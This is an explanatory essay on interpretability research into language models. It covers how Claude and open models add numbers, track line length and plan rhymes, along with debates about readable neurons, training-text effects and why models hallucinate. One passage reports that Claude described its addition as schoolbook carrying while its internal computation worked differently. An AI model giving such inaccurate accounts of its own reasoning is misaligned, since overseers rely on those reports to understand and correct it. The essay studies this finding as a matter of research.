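Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses neither memorized sums nor the longhand method taught in schools to add numbers. A model could memorize the sums of numbers from 0 to 99, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two of them and many appear in text.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. In the approximate route, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route is exact but covers only the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Each route alone leaves several possible answers, but together they leave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

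The last-digit route relies on a lookup table, since the model has memorized the sums of single digits, as most people have. The table needs only 100 entries, and the model also uses it in text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute when an observation ended. The observation started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

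When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its internal activity showed the same two routes as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. If so, "parrot" describes Claude's explanation better than its arithmetic.

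Models can also chain such steps without writing them out. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens's top reading becomes 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Changing the activity at those depths confirmed the order.

### Rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined how several open models do arithmetic and found many neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb, but no general procedure. One neuron might respond whenever the result lies between 150 and 180, for example, and raise the scores of all the numbers in that range, while another responds to results with a particular last digit. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the active rules than any other number. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum tended to make the model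 get that sum wrong.

A collection of rules like this is more than a table of answers, because it can handle sums that were never in the training text. It also differs from a schoolbook algorithm such as longhand addition, which works on numbers of any length, because rules of thumb work only where enough of them overlap to single out one answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method, which combines a rough range for the sum with its last digit, looks like a tidy version of the same approach.

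Later work found more order among the rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that three open models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that climbs as the number grows and circles at regular intervals. The height gives the number's rough size, and the position on a circle that repeats every ten gives its last digit. To add, the models in effect rotate the point, like moving a clock hand forward. This accounts for much, but not all, of how the models add.

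The Othello network also seems to build its picture of the board from small rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network computes the state of each square from many local patterns, such as a recent move on a particular nearby square. So a model can assemble an accurate picture of something piecemeal. It can also predict well without learning the general law, as the network trained on planetary orbits did.

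### Counting characters along a curve

A line break is a token, so a model that predicts where a line of text will end is predicting the next token. Many documents, such as old emails, keep every line within a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model needs that width, the number of characters on the current line, and the length of the next word. If the limit is 60 characters, the current line has 54, and the next word is "different", the word won't fit, so the next token is a line break.

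Counts of which words follow which are nearly useless for predicting line breaks. In English text wrapped at 70 characters, roughly one word in twelve ends a line, and it is hard to tell which from the words themselves.

The task is also awkward for a language model because it receives tokens, not characters. "Different" may arrive as a single token, which doesn't show that it has nine letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku manages anyway. The model has learned how long tokens are, and it adds up their lengths along the line and represents the running total as a position on a curve. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain are active when the animal is in a particular spot. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can compare the total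 with the line width and estimate how much room is left.

Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten tries to explain why the model uses a curve. The model could use a separate dimension for each count from 1 to 100, but that would take up a lot of room. It could instead use a single dimension, with larger values for later positions, but networks can't handle one value precisely enough to tell 54 from 55. A curve that winds through six dimensions is a compromise.

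Gurnee and colleagues checked their account with interventions. They also found strings of characters that throw the count off, rather like optical illusions.

The model doesn't seem to keep this count in a form it can put into words. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, a model continued a passage and broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties, the break stayed where it was. When they asked the model for the count, numbers appeared through the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65, and when they asked for only the first letter of the number, it changed F to S. A failed intervention can mean that the researchers changed the wrong thing, so someone who had tried only the line-breaking swap might have wrongly concluded that the model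 wasn't counting at all.

It's less clear how widely models use such curves. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in three smaller open models, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or how far a line is indented. They found similar curves where the model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens, but more complicated structures or nothing coherent where it had to combine information from many positions or extract it from the meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* adds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how good it is at line breaks.

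### How readable is a whole model?

Lindsey and colleagues selected the Dallas and addition diagrams from their successes. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover only a small part of what the model does. Their method takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it misses any step that works by redirecting attention. On the remaining prompts, the model might use similar steps that the method can't detect, or something cruder. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

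In late 2026 several researchers argued that models are easier to read than this suggests. Anthropic had built its substitute because of the widespread view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this view rests largely on misread evidence. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it studied an older model with weaker tools.

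Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts much less when researchers consider what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

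Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

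A model made of readable neurons can still be very hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would take nearly three million words. Goodfire's 92.2% figure also left out a group of neurons that is always on. Including them raises the share of active neurons needed by the model Goodfire tested from about 8% to about 12%.

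These results all come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to the companies' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of them do. In their survey chapter *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) think the field is still far from its goal of explaining everything language models do.

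### Lookup tables and word pairs

The interventions refute the claim that language models are lookup tables. A model that only looked up stored continuations would have no internal representation of Texas to replace with California, and it couldn't respond correctly to an Othello board that no game can reach. Language models do contain small lookup tables, such as the one for single digits, and can recite passages word for word.

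Models also do more than track which words tend to appear together. Besides the line breaks, there is good evidence from translation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active in all three. They then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each language. If the model had kept separate word statistics for French and Chinese, an edit copied from English shouldn't have worked in them.

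Models also use simple associations. In arithmetic prompts, for instance, features for the equals sign directly raise the scores of numbers, whatever the sum. Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest patterns that the J-lens picks out, throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. So much of ordinary chatbot conversation may not need multi-step reasoning like that in the Dallas example. It may still need more than associations between pairs of words, because the line-break count also works without those patterns.

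"It's only pattern matching" is harder to refute because it is vaguer. If it counts as a pattern that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, then the claim is true of Claude's addition, and also of much of a schoolchild's. The experiments don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about reference either, since they show that the Texas features connect a city to a capital but not that they connect to any actual place. Anthropic also acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether Claude feels anything.

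Finding a mechanism for one prompt also doesn't rule out recall on another. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychology test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed, but it often failed when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, as a model that had memorized the standard puzzle would. Other researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared when they stated that the person could see through the bag. GPT-3.5 may have been able to track beliefs but not known that a transparent bag lets people see what is inside. Its answers alone are consistent with both this explanation and memorization.

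## Does a model look further ahead than the next token?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, choosing sensible words one at a time and picking a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. The researchers report that they expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

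The researchers traced the features behind "rabbit", much as they had for Dallas and Austin. They found important ones at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. When they steered the model towards "green" at one token at a time, the final word changed only if that token was the line break. So the last word depended on activity several tokens before it.

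The same features influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Without the "rabbit" features, the model worded the line differently, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had injected, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% includes every line that ended with the injected word, whether or not the earlier words led up to it. One of the successes was a poem about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tools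 may have missed the plan.

A model can hold a plan while it outputs one token at a time because its activity at earlier tokens stays available. When it computes the last word of a line, its attention layers can still use what it computed at the line break, although the software that picks the tokens has no access to that activity.

### When does a future word count as a plan?

A probe that can read a future word from a model's activity hasn't necessarily found a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, but the model has no need to plan. They therefore say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a word or idea that meets two conditions:

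1. The representation causes the model to output that word or idea more than one token later (forward planning).
2. It also causes the model to write a context that suits the word or idea (backward planning).

A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might meet only the first condition. It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model could write "is" without representing Austin.

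Hanna and Ameisen also revisited an earlier experiment that had treated a successful probe as evidence of planning. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from activity at the end of the prompt. They then replaced all the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words leading up to the animal were also generic, such as "small, curious" before "fox", which could describe many other animals.

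### "An" before "accountant"

Predicting the next token sometimes requires predicting the words after it. Suppose the text "Someone who handles financial records is" will continue with "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.2, or "an auditor" with probability 0.1. The right probability for "an" is then 0.8, which a model can't work out without taking into account which noun will follow.

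Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. The correct article was "a" in 353 of them, so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The larger ones chose "an" more often when it was correct, but they did so more than 80% of the time only at 14 billion parameters.

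In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" where it belonged. Where a model had wrongly favored "a", multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without a plan. The interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these smaller models had part of the mechanism even though they often failed to use it.

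When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This suggests that the "accountant" features work largely through separate features for the article, rather than boosting "an" directly as a word association might. They also found similar planning features when the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is much less plausible here. Small models could do the subtraction that gave the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

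Success on one task didn't carry over to every similar task. Models chose "is" reliably once they reached 8 billion parameters. But in Spanish, where the noun's gender decides between "el" and "la", no model chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and changing the planning features had little effect.

### Couplets in the Qwen models

To choose the right article, a model needs to look only a token or two ahead, whereas "rabbit" came at the end of a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore gave the Qwen models 985 opening lines to complete as couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly by a different method from the one found in Claude.

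The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused it to attend to the end of the first line and pick up the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened those features early in the line, the larger models produced the rhyme more than two words too early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

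The researchers then weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely, since a model steered towards it produced it about as often after the old words as after the new ones.

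The models showed signs of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features midway through ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote words that led up to the boosted word, as in "had a recurring dream". But in the best case, only 10% of the outputs included the word, led up to it and stayed coherent.

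### Rhymes a model stores but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares what probes can detect at the line break with what models use there. It covers 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, about eight tokens in advance. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each token is.

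To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activity from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked which word the second line rhymed with. When the swap worked, the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

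Swapping the activity at the line break in a single layer redirected up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes, but almost none of the other large models' rhymes. The table shows the results of swapping it in every layer at once.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the first line's last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
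| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All five models kept track of the rhyme, but four of them took it from the rhyming word itself. In the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on the last word of the line until around layer 30, about halfway through the network, and on the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the parts of attention layers that copy information between tokens. Swapping only the information those heads copied from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes.

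The contrast between the models is large, but the 63% is a rough estimate. It comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it, so it can't show that Gemma-3-27B meets Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

### Why another study found planning everywhere

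Maar, Paperno and colleagues had reached a much broader conclusion in *What's the Plan?* (January 2026). They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning, their term for latent planning, "a universal mechanism". Many of their models came from the same families, including Qwen3.

The researchers steered each model by changing its activity at a single token. To switch rhymes, they averaged the model's activity over lines with each rhyme and added one and a half times the difference between the averages. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model Gemma2 9B wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards rhymes with "pain", it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain". The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, introducing "sun", which helps make "rain" a natural ending.

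Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to finish the line. With no rhyme left to match, a word like "trick" should appear no more often than chance unless the rest of the line leads towards it. Every model produced such words more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

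The two studies' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two of the model sizes Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, but they also found that Gemma3 27B used the line break while the Qwen and Llama models didn't. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line.

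Whether changing a model's activity at the last word of a line reveals a plan is debatable. A model that has just read "fright" has to represent something about how the word sounds. If researchers swap in the activity for "fear", the model should later rhyme with "fear", just as it would if they had typed "fear". A model that doesn't plan, and only looks back for a rhyme at the end of the next line, would do the same. Ma and Rui therefore describe these models as relying on the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues see planning because the words between the swapped word and the rhyme change as well.

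The two tests of backward planning also measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word. A model that is still rhyming can find a suitable word for many different lines, so their test could miss slight preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme, so their test is more sensitive. But a line could pass it because of its last few words alone, such as "golden" before "light", and Hanna and Ameisen had already found signs of planning over such a short span.

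Shared subject matter could also explain part of the result. A line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and so is the next line, which makes another word ending in "-ight" more likely even without a plan. The steering results are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, since the average activity for "-ight" lines may represent their usual subjects as well as their sound.

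Planning for a sound is also easier than planning for a specific word. The "rabbit" example involved a specific word, whereas Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards whole families of rhymes. When they tried to make a model end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that only larger models may plan for specific words.

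The results on choosing between "a" and "an" conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye" and steered the models towards "heart". In all 23 models, "an" became less common and "a" more common. This shows that a representation of the answer can influence the article. Hanna and Ameisen instead measured whether a model reliably chooses the right article without steering. Maar and colleagues also used easier questions, keeping only those that at least two of three small models had answered correctly.

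One of the smaller experiments distinguishes planning an answer from happening to choose a verb that leads to it. The researchers told Gemma3 27B that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, and steered it towards the answer "1". It wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, it never wrote "1", so the verb alone hadn't produced the wrong number. This prompt was unusually responsive, however. Across the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9% of the time.

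### Searches that find nothing

In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* reported a closer replication of the Claude experiment on open models. Changing features at the line break did not affect the rhyme in any case tested. But these models were up to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the substitute networks used to find features were 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's. The method also looked only for features that produce a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in another form.

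A search that finds evidence of planning can mislead too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on path-finding puzzles retain information about correct routes they didn't take. But Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe that can identify the chosen route may be able to infer the other by elimination. In a similar test that Sion designed to prevent this, the probe was right 52% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

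How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, the information faded quickly when models generated strings from a simple grammar but lasted much longer when they had to find a path.

### One token at a time

"One token at a time" accurately describes how these models produce output. Claude's "rabbit" features made the line more likely to end in "rabbit", but sampling an unlikely token halfway through could still have led to a different ending.

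The phrase is wrong if it means that the model calculates each token from scratch without taking any later tokens into account. In Claude, activity at the line break helped determine both the last word of the next line and the words leading up to it. The larger Qwen models also used a representation of a noun to choose the article before it.

Maar and colleagues discuss an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. This constraint may limit how elaborate an unwritten plan can be, but a rhyme needs only a simple one. People also plan ahead when they speak, despite their limited planning abilities. A model can also write out a longer plan and read it back, but this isn't latent planning because the plan is part of the output.

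Even when the Qwen models improvised their rhymes, they used not only word frequencies but also their position in the line and a sound from the previous line.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from the rabbit couplet that models plan in general. Anthropic came close to this when it wrote that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The evidence came from poetry, where it helps to choose the ending first, and the researchers had found planned words in only about half the poems. The open models in these studies are also much smaller than today's leading systems, and their training may matter as well as their size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

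Size alone doesn't explain where planning appears. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, yet it made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui detected no use of it in Gemma-3-12B, which is from the same family as Gemma-3-27B.

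## What does the training objective explain about a model's behaviour?

If training to predict text shaped a language model's behaviour, the model's mistakes should reflect that training. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted which mistakes to expect and tested for them in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

McCoy and colleagues predicted how language models would perform from the task they were trained on, an approach borrowed from biology. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so you would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does beat the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried seeds, on tests of spatial memory. Because language models learn by predicting Internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on tasks that often appear online, and better when the right answer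 is a likely piece of text, even for tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with the answer.

### Decoding a cipher

Decoding a shift cipher is a task of this kind. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" To decode a message, you count back the same number of places, and the method is the same for every shift and message.

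Bayes' rule suggests why likelihood might matter anyway:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English text. For a perfect decoder, the second factor doesn't matter because only one answer fits. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some probability to answers that almost fit. Suppose "owl" scores 20 times higher than "own" on the first factor, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely after "Are they now building a bridge of their". The model should then give "own" 50 times the probability of "owl".

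McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Their main test used a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answers were ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% when they were jumbled words. In some errors it replaced the correct word with a more common one, writing "own" for "owl" and "big responsibility" for "beige responsibility". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it sometimes ignored the message and produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

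GPT-4 also did much better with common shifts. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with a shift of 2.

The most convincing test of the theory involved sorting. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. As the theory predicted, GPT-4 did better with the more common order, sorting 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, descending and ascending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%, which fits the theory's prediction of no gap. The result for numbers is also evidence against the explanation that sorting backwards is simply harder.

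These results support a limited version of the deflationary description. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly do not claim that models can't do the harder ones. The predictions also depend more on the training text than on whether the model is trained to predict the next token. A model trained to fill in blanks in the same text would encounter the same common and rare tasks, and would probably make similar mistakes.

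### After training for reasoning

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On the cipher, o1 was more accurate than GPT-4 but still did better when the answer was more likely. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and even the lower figure was close to GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary sentences.

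How common the task was mattered much less for o1. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words but only 3% of the time from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. o1 used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which suggests that the unusual task was still harder for it. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

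This was a weaker test of the approach than the first study, because either result would have fit the approach. McCoy and colleagues had allowed that o1 might lose the effect, because its developers had trained it for reasoning, or keep it, because it had probably also learned to predict text.

*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) later found something similar in GPT-5. It gave the model short programs in a standard form and in an alternative form that went against normal expectations. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unusual programs but got fewer right, and a larger token allowance didn't fix the problem. This is weaker evidence than the sorting test because it relies on a judgment that the programs are unusual, not on a count from training text. GPT-5 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the size of the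 effect in those models is an open question.

### Birthdays that appear once

The training objective also gives a reason to expect models to make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

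Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of things seen once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. A model whose probabilities match the text must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. You can't work out a birthday from anything else about the person, so the model can't tell which of 365 dates is right, and nearly all of these birthdays will be false.

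Their more general result also covers other kinds of error:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The share of a model's statements that are false is at least twice its misclassification rate on a certain test, minus |V|/|E| and minus δ. The test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones, sorted by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. The misclassification rate is the share sorted wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false answers. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point. δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in real text. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is small, at least 19% or so of the model's statements will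 be false.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly. Training for prediction pushes the calibration error, δ, toward zero, because whenever δ is large, raising or lowering the model's probabilities above a threshold would reduce the loss. This applies only to base models. Later training can move a model away from matching its training text, so false statements aren't inevitable in a finished chatbot.

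The proof doesn't use next-word prediction. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text, in whatever order the model produces it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about zero to about 50%. Small transformers trained on invented biographies showed the same trend.

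The formula also implies that making a model's probabilities less accurate might make it more truthful. Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In one small transformer, this worsened calibration and cut false statements by about 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. The theory doesn't explain why the timing should matter.

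The argument also leaves out some of the best-known errors. An earlier version, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to make models get arithmetic wrong or invent references to books and articles, which tend to appear more than once in the training text. Yet chatbots were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues mention several other causes of error, including models that fit a pattern badly, questions unlike the training text, and mistakes in that text. With so many causes, it is easy to find one that fits any particular error afterwards. The prediction about facts that appear only once is much easier to prove wrong, because someone can count those facts before testing the model.

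### The same statistic and new discoveries

Facts that appear once in the training data also predict a model's success at scientific discovery, a task people don't usually associate with autocomplete. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery, like an invented birthday, is a statement the model has never seen. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both model families tested, models made more correct discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared once.

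Unlike birthdays, science has rules that make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If a quarter of the plausible statements a model proposes are true, it will make one discovery for every three false proposals. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the number of facts that appear once in the training text, plus the model's calibration error, limits its expected share of discoveries. So the statistics of the training text predict how much new material a model will produce, but whether that material is true depends on the subject and on how well the model has learned the subject's rules.

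### Why later training doesn't remove guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

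"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and subtracting points for mistakes. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model that was 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say that it doesn't know. This is a good argument about incentives, but to show how much the usual scoring contributes to hallucination, developers would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results.

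A student would have the same reason to guess, so the argument doesn't depend on text prediction. Someone who knew only how a base model learns would miss this argument.

### Tracing outputs to the training text

Taken most literally, "just next-token prediction" means that a model repeats the frequencies of its training text. Izzo's July 2026 counts for the Pythia models supported this for only a fifth of the sample. Most of the best matches were templates and standard pieces of code, which appeared thousands of times and nearly always continued the same way.

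The counts were a poor guide to the rest, for two reasons. Many of the worst mismatches were passages that appeared only once or twice. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" appeared once, so a model that copied the frequencies would be certain of the next word. The largest model more sensibly spread its probability over many words. Models' probabilities were also far from the frequencies for some very common phrases that can continue in many ways. One opening of a line of Java code appeared 14,151 times, but almost any variable name could follow it, and the model still didn't match the frequencies.

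Most text appears too rarely in the training data for counts of what follows it to be useful. A string of 20 or more tokens rarely appears twice, except inside a longer duplicate, and a chatbot conversation is usually much longer than that. Counts can therefore explain why a model completes a standard form correctly, but they can't directly explain its answer to a question nobody has asked before.

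### The r's in "strawberry"

Chatbots used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", and people often cited this as evidence that chatbots only predict words. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the mistake to how text is split into tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the paper compares the mistake to a failure of perception rather than of reasoning.

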